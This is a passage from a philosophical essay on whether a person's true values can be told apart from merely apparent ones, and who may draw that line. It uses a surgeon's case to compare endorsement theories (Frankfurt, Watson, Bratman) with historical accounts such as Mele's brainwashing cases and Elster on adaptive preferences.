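# True and apparent values: whether the distinction is coherent, and who may draw it

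## What it can mean to call a value true or only apparent

People want things that conflict, and they and the people around them tend to say that some of these wants reflect their true values while the rest come from habit, pressure, confusion or weakness. Philosophers have tried to explain the basis for this distinction. Economists need some version of it to decide which preferences a policy should satisfy, and doctors and judges rely on it when they ask what a patient really wants. It is not obvious that they are all drawing the same distinction, or that any version of it is sound.

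Anna is a surgeon of 45. Five things are true of her:

1. She works seventy hours a week and turns down leave.
2. She says that her children matter more to her than her work.
3. She wishes the pull of work were weaker.
4. She got her drive from parents who praised only achievement.
5. She would cut her hours after a quiet month away, but not after a month spent leading a new ward.

A colleague might say that surgery is Anna's life, while her sister might say that Anna is still trying to please their parents. Both can point to something on the list, and they may be talking about different things.

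### Desires, preferences and values

On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes this theory alongside rivals that tie desire to pleasure, to the appearance of goodness or to the direction of a person's attention. On the first theory, Anna's seventy-hour weeks come close to proving that she strongly desires to work. They are weaker evidence if desire is a matter of what pleases her, since she could work those hours and find most of them a grind.

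An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. One desire can be both, as when a father wants his daughter to do well for her sake and also because he would lose sleep if she did badly. A third, less familiar kind is the realizer desire, which is a desire for an instance of something one wants rather than a means to it. Anna has a realizer desire if she wants to be home for supper because being there is part of caring for her children.

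A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as Anna's wish that her ambition had a weaker pull on her. Such desires are often instrumental. A man kept awake by a drunk in the street may have an urge to shout but want not to act on it, simply because he does not want rocks thrown at his window. So we cannot tell from Anna's wish whether she disowns her ambition or just wants more sleep.

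Preferences are comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats them as subjective evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y". They differ from desires, which can have a single object, and from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. When Anna says that her children matter more than her work, she reports a preference, and she could be right even if she cares a great deal about both.

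A value is something a person cares about or judges worth pursuing for its own sake. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone looking for a restaurant in which to reconnect with a close friend needs it to be open and wants it to allow some intimacy, but only the wish for intimacy expresses a value.

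*Free Agency* (Watson 1975) makes the classic case for distinguishing what people value from what they desire. In its example, a squash player suffering a humiliating defeat wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, though he places no value on the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson admitted that such stark cases may be rare. More commonly, a person values what she desires, but the strength of her desire is out of proportion to how much she values it. Anna could easily be like this. If she thinks surgery well worth doing and ranks her children above it, but the work still moves her more, her timetable does not contradict what she says.

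Watson went on to identify a person's values with the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. As Kubala recounts in *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (2017), Watson later conceded that he had conflated valuing something with judging it good. A reader can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without having any emotional stake in them. The definition above uses "or" because caring about a thing and judging it worth pursuing usually go together, but not always, and several of the harder cases involve one without the other.

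### Four meanings of "only apparent"

A value is true, relative to a given test, if it counts as the person's own under that test. It is apparent if her words or actions suggest that she holds it but it does not count as hers under the test. "True" here does not mean "good". In everyday speech, people use the distinction more loosely. When they say that someone only seems to value something, they may mean that she is wrong about a fact or about how to achieve her ends, that she misreports what she cares about, that the value she holds is not her own, or that it is her own but she is wrong to hold it.

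Mistakes about facts are the easy case. Suppose a man is tempted to eat a plastic apple because he thinks it is real. The blog post *Theorizing about desire* (2008) uses this example to ask what a theory of desire is for. Intuitively, he does desire to eat the apple, but a theory meant to pick out desires whose fulfilment is good for the person should exclude this one. Either way, his mistake is clear, because telling him the apple is plastic would remove the temptation without changing his taste for apples. Mistakes about means work the same way. A woman who takes antibiotics for a cold wants to get rid of the cold, so taking the pills is a mistake by her own standards. An observer can discount wants like these without deciding which of a person's deeper aims are really hers, so there is little to dispute.

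The agreement is limited, though. The economist John Harsanyi held that informed preferences should replace actual ones in normative questions, a claim that *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* takes as its starting point. "Informed" can mean knowing that the apple is plastic, or it can mean knowing everything that bears on one's life. Knowing that much might change what a person wants for its own sake instead of correcting her beliefs about how to get it. If Anna turned down leave because she wrongly believed that the hospital could not cover for her, that would be a simple mistake, and someone could show her the rota. The five facts include no mistaken belief of this kind, so anyone who calls her devotion to work only apparent must have one of the other complaints in mind, all of which are disputed.

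Take misreports. Kubala's example is Rafael, who thinks that professional sport is a waste of time. He is living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, and he starts watching matches in pubs, learning about the German players and arguing about them with friends. When Spain scores in the final he is frustrated, and he feels that frustration is the fitting response. Asked at that stage whether he cared about football, he might well say no, and on Kubala's view he would be mistaken. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had laid down four conditions for valuing something:

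- the person believes it valuable;
- she is open to a range of emotions about it;
- she experiences those emotions as appropriate;
- she treats considerations to do with it as reasons for action.

Rafael meets all of these conditions except the belief. Even after he notices his enthusiasm, he denies that football is a worthy pursuit, but Kubala holds that he still values it. A defender of Scheffler can reply that Rafael values only the excitement of the tournament. We can at least partly check this reply by seeing whether he keeps watching football after the tournament ends or loses interest.

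The opposite error would be to claim a value one no longer has. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, describe Barak, once a devoted partner to Abby and now severely depressed. He makes no effort to resolve tensions between them, her good and bad news hardly affects him, and he gives her needs no special weight when he decides what to do. He still says, sincerely, that he values their partnership. Jahn and Beck distinguish two conceptions of valuing that give different answers about whether he is right. On the surface-account, valuing a partnership just is having enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate, so Barak no longer values his. On the layer-account, valuing is a mental state that represents the partnership as valuable. That state normally produces the dispositions but can exist without them, so what Barak says may be true.

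Anna's hours alone are not enough to use the surface-account against her, because they are evidence about only one kind of disposition. What she feels when a child is ill and how much weight she gives a school concert when she plans her week also count, and the description of the case includes neither.

A sincere report can also mislead because of when the person makes it. Watson noticed that some desires influence a person's judgment for as long as they last. While she has the desire, she is inclined to call its object worthwhile, but before and afterwards she thinks otherwise, and when calm she may regret having been swayed. The month leading a new ward might affect Anna like that, and the five facts don't rule out that the quiet month away might do the same.

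Someone who says that a value is not a person's own still accepts that it really influences her. Watson imagined a man whose upbringing left him averse to divorce in all cases, even though he sees no justification for continuing his own marriage. Watson would call this aversion a desire rather than a value, because it rests solely on acculturation and the man's present judgment does not support it. Watson differs largely in terminology from writers who would call the aversion an inauthentic value, meaning one that is not the man's own in the sense their theory specifies.

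How far an upbringing can disqualify a person's values is more than a question of labels. Everyone's values have a history, and on Watson's account that history alone doesn't disqualify them. If Anna now judges surgery worth doing, the fact that her parents instilled the ambition is no reason to discount it. Someone who thinks that origins matter in their own right will also want to know how that early praise affected her capacity to judge. Philosophers broadly agree that brainwashing and addiction are paradigm threats to self-government, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), they have reached no consensus on exactly why.

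Lastly, a value can be a person's own and still be criticized as wrong. A man who has spent ten years trying to ruin a former business partner may know the facts, describe his aim accurately, have adopted it from nobody else and stand behind it. Someone who objects to his project can accept that he cares about it and still think that he should not. Self-government does not rule out this kind of error, because a person can govern herself without appreciating the difference between right and wrong.

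This last complaint makes sense only if caring can be correct or incorrect. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano thought it could, and defined the good as "that which can be loved with a love that is correct" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*). Ralph Barton Perry, whom Watson cites as an opponent, held that any object of interest is "eo ipso invested with value", where "interest" means any liking, desire or seeking. If Perry is right, the ruin of the business partner has at least some value because the man seeks it, and critics can object only to the harm or loss it brings. In Anna's case, the complaint would be that nobody should put an operating list ahead of their children's childhood, however wholeheartedly they do it. Learning more about Anna's psychology would not be enough to establish that.

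### Whether there is a fact, who could know it, and who may act on it

Suppose Anna's husband tells her, "You don't really want the new ward," and then writes to the hospital to decline the post in her name. He has assumed that there is a fact about what she truly values, that he knows it, and that knowing it entitles him to act for her. People often fail to separate these assumptions, partly because the word "really" can express all three. But such a fact could exist without his knowing it, and even if he knew it, he might have no right to decline the post for her.

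The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that can be closed in exactly one way from gaps that can be closed in several ways and gaps that cannot be closed at all. If someone has merely failed to reflect, she may already have a complete preference that she has yet to discover. Anna's case may be different. The quiet month would lead her to settle the matter one way and the month on the ward the other way, and perhaps nothing about her today makes either outcome the right one. If so, there is no fact yet for her husband to know. Watson also allowed for this. He thought that a person must judge from some standpoint, but that the standpoint may be partly indeterminate and contain conflicts she cannot resolve.

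If there is a fact about what a person values, the next difficulty is evidence, and what counts as evidence depends largely on what valuing is. On the surface-account, Abby may be better placed than Barak to say whether he still values their partnership, since she sees what he does and he is relying on what he tells himself. On the layer-account, behaviour is a symptom of valuing, so a value could survive with hardly any outward sign, and Barak's word would carry more weight. Watson saw no easy way of distinguishing valuing from desiring by behaviour, because to value something is in part to be disposed to try to get it. But he thought that if a person were never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in the right circumstances, that would count against the claim that she held it.

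Practical authority, the right to decide something, is different from knowing the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy traces one kind of authority to agency itself, because only Anna can initiate Anna's actions. She therefore has to treat her own judgment about what to do as authoritative, however unwise it may be. Even if she resolves to do whatever her husband advises, the resolution is hers. This is a good reason to deny that knowing better automatically gives someone else her authority. It does not show that nobody may ever interfere with her, because she can keep this inner authority while others block what she decides to do. Any claim about what a husband, an employer or a court may do therefore needs its own argument, even if everybody agrees about what Anna truly values.

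### The tests

The main proposals for drawing the line differ first in which facts about a person are relevant. Endorsement tests depend on whether Anna stands behind a desire, for instance by wanting to have it, so her wish for a weaker pull is relevant. Tests of origin depend on how she acquired her drive, which makes her parents relevant. Idealization tests depend on what she would want if she were better placed to judge. In Peter Railton's version, which Murphy (1999) quotes, that means judging from a standpoint "fully and vividly informed" and free of certain errors in reasoning. The two imagined months are a crude attempt at this. An economist who works with revealed preferences, which are attributed on the evidence of choices, will begin with the seventy hours and the refused leave. Experiments on how ordinary observers pick out someone's "true self" provide further evidence, though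 they bear on how people draw the line and not directly on where it lies. By an external standard, one that does not depend on what Anna values or would value, her devotion to work could be mistaken whatever she endorses, remembers or chooses.

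## The values a person endorses on reflection

A person can want something and wish that she didn't, as Anna does, and as smokers do when they are trying to quit. Endorsement tests treat the wants she stands behind as truly hers, while the others, however strong, merely happen in her. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher most closely associated with this idea, compared the mind with the body. In a passage that Scanlon quotes, he argued that some of what goes on in a person's mind has its source outside him, and that he is passive towards it. A craving may be like a twitch in Anna's hand, which is a movement of her hand but not one she makes.

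The hard part is to say what standing behind a desire consists in.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt gave his first answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). It begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. A person can have such a desire without feeling anything, and even while believing that she lacks it. Her will, as Frankfurt uses the term, is the first-order desire that moves her when she acts, or would move her if she acted. It can differ from her intention. She may firmly intend to leave work at six and still be at her desk at nine because a competing desire was stronger.

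People also have desires about their desires, but only some of these concern which desire they want to move them to act. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it, and he might sensibly put it out of reach before the craving arrives. By contrast, a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work must already have that desire. Frankfurt called this second kind of desire a second-order volition, and he held that nobody counts as a person without having some.

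To show what second-order volitions do, Frankfurt described three drug addicts with the same physiological condition, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants to take it and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. He struggles but always loses. Both desires are literally his, but by forming this volition he makes the desire to refrain "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other. He can therefore intelligibly say that he takes the drug against his will.

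The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he does not care which of them wins. He may reason well and plan carefully how to get his supply, but it never occurs to him to ask whether he wants the will he has. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. According to Frankfurt, his will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not, but he takes the drug freely, because he also wants the craving to move him.

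So the test can give three different results for the same craving and behaviour. The desire for the drug is the willing addict's own, the unwilling addict has disowned it, and the wanton has no attitude toward it for the test to assess. Someone who watched them buy and use the drug could not tell them apart.

Frankfurt proposed the test as part of a theory of free will, though, and we need to be careful when we apply it to values. He allowed that a person may form a second-order volition capriciously, for any reason or none. A desire that passes the test can therefore belong to someone without being one of her values.

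### What endorses the endorsement

Suppose the unwilling addict is also tired of fighting and has a third-order desire to stop wanting to be clean. Why should his second-order volition still represent what he truly values? If it does so because he endorses it, that endorsement must itself be endorsed, and so on without end. If it can do so without being endorsed, it is unclear why the craving needed endorsement.

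Watson pressed this regress in 1975 and also questioned the authority of second-order volitions. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding it to a conflict only adds another competing desire. An agent could even be a wanton about her second-order volitions, having them without caring which prevails. A desire's order depends only on what the desire is about, so it doesn't settle whether Anna's ambition or her wish to weaken it is more hers. The authority objection would hold even if the regress had a natural stopping point.

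Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In the 1971 essay he wrote that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep a person from forming desires of ever higher orders. But he thought that a decisive commitment ends the series without cutting it off arbitrarily. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work, and someone asks whether he wants to want this, he can properly answer that the question does not arise. Watson found this reply either lame or self-defeating. If "decisive" means only that the person will permit no more questions, stopping there is arbitrary. If the commitment does confer authority, the orders of desire are unnecessary, because a person can commit herself directly to a course of action.

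Frankfurt accepted part of this criticism. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, by Peeters, traces Frankfurt's attempts to repair his account, beginning with *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, where he tried to explain what makes a commitment decisive. The central comparison, highlighted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is with someone who checks a sum repeatedly. That person could keep checking forever, but may reasonably stop once confident that another check would give the same answer.

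The comparison does establish that a stopping place need not be arbitrary just because we could always ask another question. But a sum has a correct answer before anyone checks it, and each check is evidence of that answer. Anna's commitment is supposed to *make* a desire hers, so it is hard to see what her earlier rounds of reflection could have been evidence of. If there was already a fact about where she stood, she merely reports it when she decides, and we still need an account of that fact.

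According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, an absence of "restlessness or resistance" to them. Satisfaction in this sense is the lack of any inclination to change things, rather than a further desire or decision, so it does not need endorsing and the regress never starts. Rostbøll, in *Freedom as Satisfaction*, grants that this may solve the problem. Peeters thinks that both this repair and the earlier one stop the regress, but denies that either gives an adequate basis for personhood.

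Satisfaction does much less to show that a desire has authority, because people stop resisting for all sorts of reasons. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister reports that Michael Bratman and David Velleman each objected to Frankfurt that a person may want a desire to move her only because she is depressed or has lost interest in everything. The same causes can produce satisfaction. After a dozen failed attempts to stop, for example, the unwilling addict may be too worn down to mind his craving any more. He no longer resists it, though it is as strong as ever and he has learned nothing in favour of the drug.

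In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt required that satisfaction come from a person's appreciation of her own psychological condition. This excludes people who have never examined their condition, but not the worn-down addict, who understands his well. To exclude him, we would have to say that he gave up for a bad reason, and then the quality of his reasons would be the test rather than his satisfaction.

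Frankfurt's later account of identification is too weak to serve as a test for true values. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out that identification in the later work means acceptance, which does not require approval, so someone can identify with a desire she considers trivial. This is defensible as an account of which motives are part of a person, but we can accept a great deal about ourselves that we don't value at all.

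### Judging something good

Watson proposed distinguishing motives by their source instead of their level. A person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs, yield her all-things-considered judgments about what to do. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act. The two must largely overlap, but where they differ, she can do what she does not think worth doing.

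Watson took this model from Plato. In the view he associated with Hume, reason works out how to satisfy desires that come from elsewhere. For Plato, reason is itself a source of motivation, so thinking something good already involves wanting it. Appetite also motivates, but a person can have an appetite for something without thinking it good. Two men who both abstain from sex illustrate the difference between desiring something and valuing it. One has concluded that celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life, but he counts giving up sex as a loss. The other believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no loss in abstaining. Both desire sex, but only the first places any value on it.

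Watson's test does not automatically favour austerity, because people can value their appetites on reflection. They value a good dinner partly because they get hungry, and most would be sorry to lose their hunger even if tasteless capsules kept them fed.

Watson observed that someone deciding what to do usually begins by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of her desires she would like to be effective. If Anna concludes that she should go to the school concert, her reasons for going are also reasons to want to act on her desire to go. On this account, the second-order volition is a by-product of her judgment about what to do, which would explain why it seemed to have authority.

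The regress also stops here, or at least stops more naturally than in Frankfurt's account. A person can disown some of her ends only from the standpoint of others that she keeps, so she can't disown all of them at once. We need not ask whether she endorses her evaluation, because to judge something worth doing is to endorse it.

Watson later gave up that last step. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he conceded that a person may wholly embrace something she does not think best, because it is fun or thrilling (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes). A man might race motorcycles on Sundays even though he believes he ought to visit his father and, on reflection, thinks the visits more worthwhile. No craving overpowers him, and he has no wish to be different. He loves racing and thinks it a pity that it isn't also the best thing to do. Watson's 1975 test would imply that the racing gets the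 better of him, which seems plainly wrong.

In one of Frankfurt's more serious cases, a mother decides that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but when the time comes she finds that she can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he thought she might be glad of this, and might refuse to treat her earlier standard of what is best as decisive. He also expected that if some argument persuaded him that it was not desirable to seek his own children's well-being, he would go on loving them and would not feel alienated from that love.

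Examples like these eventually led Frankfurt to turn to love. Whittingham describes the resulting view in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, where love gives a person binding reasons and limits what she can bring herself to will. Love is a more plausible source of authority than a desire's rank in a hierarchy. But the unwilling addict can't bring himself to refuse the drug either, so such a limit isn't enough to confer authority. The mother differs from him because she is glad of her limit. Judgment is therefore not the only way to endorse something, but we still lack an account of the other way that doesn't rely on the person's acceptance of what she finds in herself.

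### Policies that last

Bratman adds a commitment that lasts over time, which he calls a self-governing policy. A person with such a policy is committed to treating a desire, or what the desire is for, as a justifying reason when she decides what to do. This requires more than wanting the desire to determine what she does, as Killmister shows with the case of Sally, who is afraid of flying. Sally knows that planes are safer than cars, but she wants her fear to determine how she travels on holiday, so she drives. She passes Frankfurt's original test, but she fails Bratman's if she is only trying to spare herself distress, because she then doesn't treat avoiding flying as an end worth having.

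A policy also lasts, and its effects on a person's life help to answer the authority objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea, plans help to make a person more than a sequence of mental states, so it is reasonable to look to them for her point of view. A sudden wish to be a different sort of person, however high its order, may do nothing to organize the next day. A policy of being home for supper affects which shifts Anna accepts in spring, what she promises her children and what she feels she has to explain when she breaks the promise. If the policy represents her point of view, it does so because it organizes her life in these ways. It also offers some protection against moods, which a momentary volition does not.

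Stability is imperfect evidence that a commitment is a person's own. A new commitment may be more hers than one she has held for thirty years, as when she finally leaves a profession she entered to please others. Bratman has a fair answer to this, since a policy adopted today can begin at once to organize what follows. But a policy can also last because reconsidering it would be difficult, or because the person has arranged everything else around it. To handle these cases, Bratman requires that she be satisfied with the policy, meaning that none of her other self-governing policies challenges it. This requirement is more definite than Frankfurt's absence of restlessness, though a sufficiently discouraged person could still meet it.

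Killmister's own puzzle suggests that part of the difficulty is that "endorse" has more than one meaning. Some people recognize in themselves an urge to sabotage their careers or relationships. They think the urge is unreasonable but still treat it as a reason to act, because they understand themselves as that kind of person. They are fully self-governing by Bratman's test, and not self-governing at all by a test for alienation. Killmister thinks both tests miss something. A person can endorse an attitude by taking it to be reasonable or by taking it to give a reason for action, and can do the second without the first. If so, it may be correct to say both that someone endorses a desire and that they don't, depending on which kind of endorsement is meant.

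On these accounts, it does not matter what a person endorses or how they came to endorse it. Watson admitted that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might therefore pass both his test and Frankfurt's, and Susan Wolf objected that someone with insane values could pass too. Other philosophers doubt that reflection should have special authority even in ordinary people.

### When reflection is the less authentic part

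In *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978), Irving Thalberg asked why we should assume that a person's attitude towards her desires is more genuinely hers than the desires are. The attitude may be timid or conventional, and anyone who takes Freud seriously will suspect that it is sometimes absorbed from a parent. A clerk might long to sing in public and be ashamed of the longing. If the shame comes with a volition to be rid of the longing, then on Frankfurt's test the shame automatically counts as more genuinely his. A friend who has seen him at a piano might reasonably think that the longing is.

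Watson had anticipated some of this. He had set aside attitudes that rest only on acculturation, and he noted that a person may judge in favour of her sexual desires and against her inhibitions. So he can discount the clerk's shame if the clerk, when calm, sees nothing wrong with singing, but not if the clerk calmly judges that singing in public is vulgar. Thalberg's question has most force in the second case. But it only removes a presumption in favour of the higher attitude. It gives no reason to presume that the longing is the authentic part, since longings can also be shallow or borrowed.

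In *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder use the example of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes what his society taught him, that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, and he resolves to turn him in. But when he meets two men hunting runaways, he finds he cannot do it. He lies to protect Jim and afterwards reproaches himself for weakness.

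If Huck wants his sense of duty to move him, as his resolution suggests, then Frankfurt's test gives the impulse that saves Jim the same standing as the unwilling addict's craving. Watson's test seems to give the same result, since Huck judges that he should turn Jim in. But Arpaly and Schroeder think that Huck deserves credit for what he did, and most readers agree with them. A defender of Watson could reply that Huck's beliefs about property are mere acculturation, like the aversion to divorce that a man keeps after he has stopped seeing any justification for it. But Huck still accepts the rule, and he concludes that he is bad for breaking it.

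On the "whole self" view that Arpaly and Schroeder propose instead, a person deserves more praise or blame for an action the better its motives are integrated into her personality. A belief or desire is well integrated if it is deep, meaning roughly that it has a strong and lasting influence on her, and if it does not conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. No part of the mind has special authority on this view. Huck's sympathy for Jim affects how he talks, what he notices and whom he misses, so it can count as his even though it goes against his explicit moral opinions. Whittingham's "horizontal" account also gives no part of the mind a governing role, but it makes self-government depend on how rich and broad a perspective the person brings to her decision.

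The view explains Huck well, but readers approve of what he does and may attribute the kindness to him only because it is kindness. A fairer test is a boy who sincerely holds humane principles but whose contempt for strangers is deep and shows in everything he does. If he turns a stranger away against his principles, the view implies that the contempt is truly his, on the same grounds as Huck's sympathy. I see no way for a defender to avoid that conclusion, and it is not absurd. The addict is a harder case. While he still has a family and a job that he loves, his craving conflicts with much else in him and is poorly integrated. If over twenty years he loses the family, the job and finally the wish to have them back because of it, the craving fits perfectly with what remains. The view then counts it as more truly his because it has destroyed what conflicted with it, which looks more like a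 defeat than a change of values.

### Anna's first three facts

Anna's long hours, her ranking of her children above her work and her wish for a weaker pull give different results on the versions above:

| Version | What decides | Her devotion to work |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1971 | which desire she wants to move her | disowned, if she wants her desire to be with her children to win; otherwise undecided |
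| Frankfurt, later | whether she is satisfied with her motives | not fully hers while she minds it |
| Watson, 1975 | what she calmly judges worth doing | a true value if she thinks surgery worth doing, but ranked below her children |
| Bratman | her standing policies about what counts as a reason | hers if turning down leave expresses such a policy |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | depth and fit with the rest of her | hers to a considerable degree, as is her love for her children |

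Her wish to feel less drawn to her work seems decisive on Frankfurt's original test, but she may only want more sleep. The wish is a volition against her work only if she wants her desire to be with her children to prevail when a late operation clashes with supper. Her husband could learn a good deal by asking which she wants to prevail on an ordinary Thursday, although she may not know.

Even on the reading least favourable to Anna's work, Frankfurt and Watson disagree about what is only apparent. For Frankfurt it is the desire that keeps her in the operating theatre, which she has disowned as the addict disowns his craving. For Watson surgery can be among her true values, and only the priority it has in her timetable is misleading. Watson's description seems better, because a surgeon who thinks her work important but gives it too many evenings is not much like an addict fighting a craving.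 Watson's later concession doesn't change this, because Anna, unlike the motorcyclist, feels compunction about what she does.

The verdict on Bratman's version depends on why she turns down leave year after year, which the three facts leave out. She may have a policy of treating her patients' needs as decisive, or she may be unable to face filling in the form each time it arrives. If she has a policy, it is a serious rival to her stated ranking within her own practical reasoning, and saying "my children come first" does not by itself defeat it. If turning down leave is a habit, she may have no settled policy on either side.

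Arpaly and Schroeder give the wish no special standing. How much it counts depends on how deep it is and how well it connects with the rest of her. If Anna plans around it, apologizes because of it and has twice looked at part-time posts, it is as much hers as the ambition is. If it comes to her only on the drive home, her sister would be wrong to treat it as the real Anna.

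## Values acquired in the wrong way

None of those verdicts depended on the fourth fact about Anna, that she got her drive from parents who praised only achievement. Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman consider only the current state of her mind, whereas her sister's complaint is about the parents. Many philosophers agree with the sister at least that some ways of acquiring a value discredit it, however firmly the person now endorses it.

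### Ann and Beth

The best-known argument that it matters how a person acquired their values comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Cyr adapts one version of it in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and then brainwashers who instil Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth and erase every value that competes with it. Beth starts staying at the office into the evening to review manuscripts.

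Beth now passes every endorsement test that Ann passes. She wants her love of philosophy to move her, judges the work worth doing and plans around it, and nothing deep in her conflicts with it. Yet it seems wrong to say that philosophy matters to her in the way it matters to Ann. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, concludes that if the two women are alike in every present respect and we still want to distinguish them, the difference must lie in their histories.

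Frankfurt would not distinguish them. He held that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits well with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends a similar conclusion using a nastier case of Mele's. Manipulators turn a woman, also called Beth, into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously injures someone, Talbert thinks the victim can reasonably blame her, because blame is a response to the ill will a person shows, and we can see how little she cares about others without knowing whether she helped to make herself like that.

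Talbert is probably right about the victim, who has been hurt by real malice. But Frankfurt and Talbert were writing about moral responsibility, and a person can be answerable for acting on a value that her friends would hesitate to call hers. Suppose that after the dean has Beth brainwashed, she cancels a long-planned walking holiday to finish a review. An old friend who knew about the brainwashing would think that somebody had done something to her, rather than that he had always been wrong about what she cared about.

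Cyr takes a position in between. He thinks Beth is responsible for what she does, but less so than Ann, because Beth had no control over the character she acts from. He compares her to a young child who has not yet shaped her own values but could examine and reshape them in time. If the same is true of owning one's values, Beth's devotion to philosophy could gradually become her own. That seems right for many people who came to a vocation by accident, but it is less convincing for Beth, because she would be examining her life by the standards the brainwashers gave her.

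### Whether the person would have resisted

John Christman proposed a test of origin in 1991. As Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes it, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if three conditions hold:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when attending to the process, or would not have resisted it had she attended.
2. Her lack of resistance did not, or would not, come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
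3. The self-reflection involved is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

A person can pass the test without having chosen the desire or even noticed it forming. Someone who has slowly come to love gardening passes if she would have been happy to let it happen. Beth fails, as she should, because her earlier self would have fought the brainwashers if she had known about them.

Indoctrination is harder to deal with when it also removes the disposition to resist. Suppose teachers in a closed sect instil in a boy both obedience and a horror of questioning it. He didn't resist and wouldn't have, so he meets the first condition, and more thorough teaching would have made him even more likely to meet it. Christman's second condition is meant to exclude him. His horror of questioning inhibits reflection, so his lack of resistance doesn't count.

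Cleverer teachers could get around this, since, as Weimer observes, a manipulator need not damage his victim's capacity for reflection. He can make the implanted values so central that she generally uses them to judge the rest of her life and seldom judges the values themselves. A boy whom the sect taught in this way might reflect every evening, reason well, deceive himself about nothing and approve of his schooling. To exclude him, we would have to say that giving someone the standards he reflects with inhibits his reflection, but every parent gives a child such standards. Christman's test works for Beth because she already had settled values that gave her a basis for resisting. Neither the boy nor Anna had such values beforehand.

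Christman later replaced the test. On the newer version, which Weimer describes, a value is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained reflection in light of how she acquired it. An advantage of this version is that we can ask her now. Weimer objects that her answer will depend on her present state of mind, so the problem of the twins returns. If the brainwashing was effective, Beth may learn everything that was done to her and feel grateful to the dean.

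Mele first pointed out that a person can acquire a desire autonomously and later stop possessing it autonomously. In his example, an addiction specialist decides, after careful thought, to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience. She later judges that she should get rid of the desire and finds that she can't. As Weimer reports, Mele went on to argue in 1995 that a value is not authentically a person's own if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and, as a result, is practically unable to shed it. These capacities include the ability to assess and revise her principles. Manipulation is the standard example of such bypassing, though some illnesses might have the same effect.

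In his 2025 paper, Mele requires only that a person lack a certain kind of bad history for her values to be autonomously hers. He imagines Athena, who springs into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values, any of which she can shed at will. If such a being is possible, he sees no reason to deny that her values are autonomously hers, even though she has no past. The bad history he describes is one in which an adult is responsible for her long-standing values until manipulators suddenly and radically reverse them without her consent. This is a convincing account of what went wrong with Beth. It does not settle whether values acquired in an ordinary childhood, however narrow, are autonomous, since a small child has no such system of values to overturn.

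### Sour grapes

Brainwashing is rare, but everyone has limited options, and a preference shaped by the lack of better ones is called an adaptive preference. The political theorist Jon Elster introduced the standard example, from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, sets out Elster's view and tries to fix its problems. Elster thought that the fox's change of mind made his preference less autonomous, but he approved of deliberate character planning, in which someone recognizes the limits of her situation and trains herself to want things she can have. An example is a runner with a ruined knee who sets out to learn to love swimming. If she instead comes to believe, without intending to, that running was never worthwhile, she is more like the fox.

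In both cases a person's desires change because of what she thinks she can get, so it is not easy to say why only one of them is objectionable. Colburn finds three answers in Elster and rejects them all:

- Sour grapes is a purely causal process. But character planning has causes too.
- Sour grapes is unconscious. But so is the way we come to want food or sleep, and nobody thinks that those desires are any less ours.
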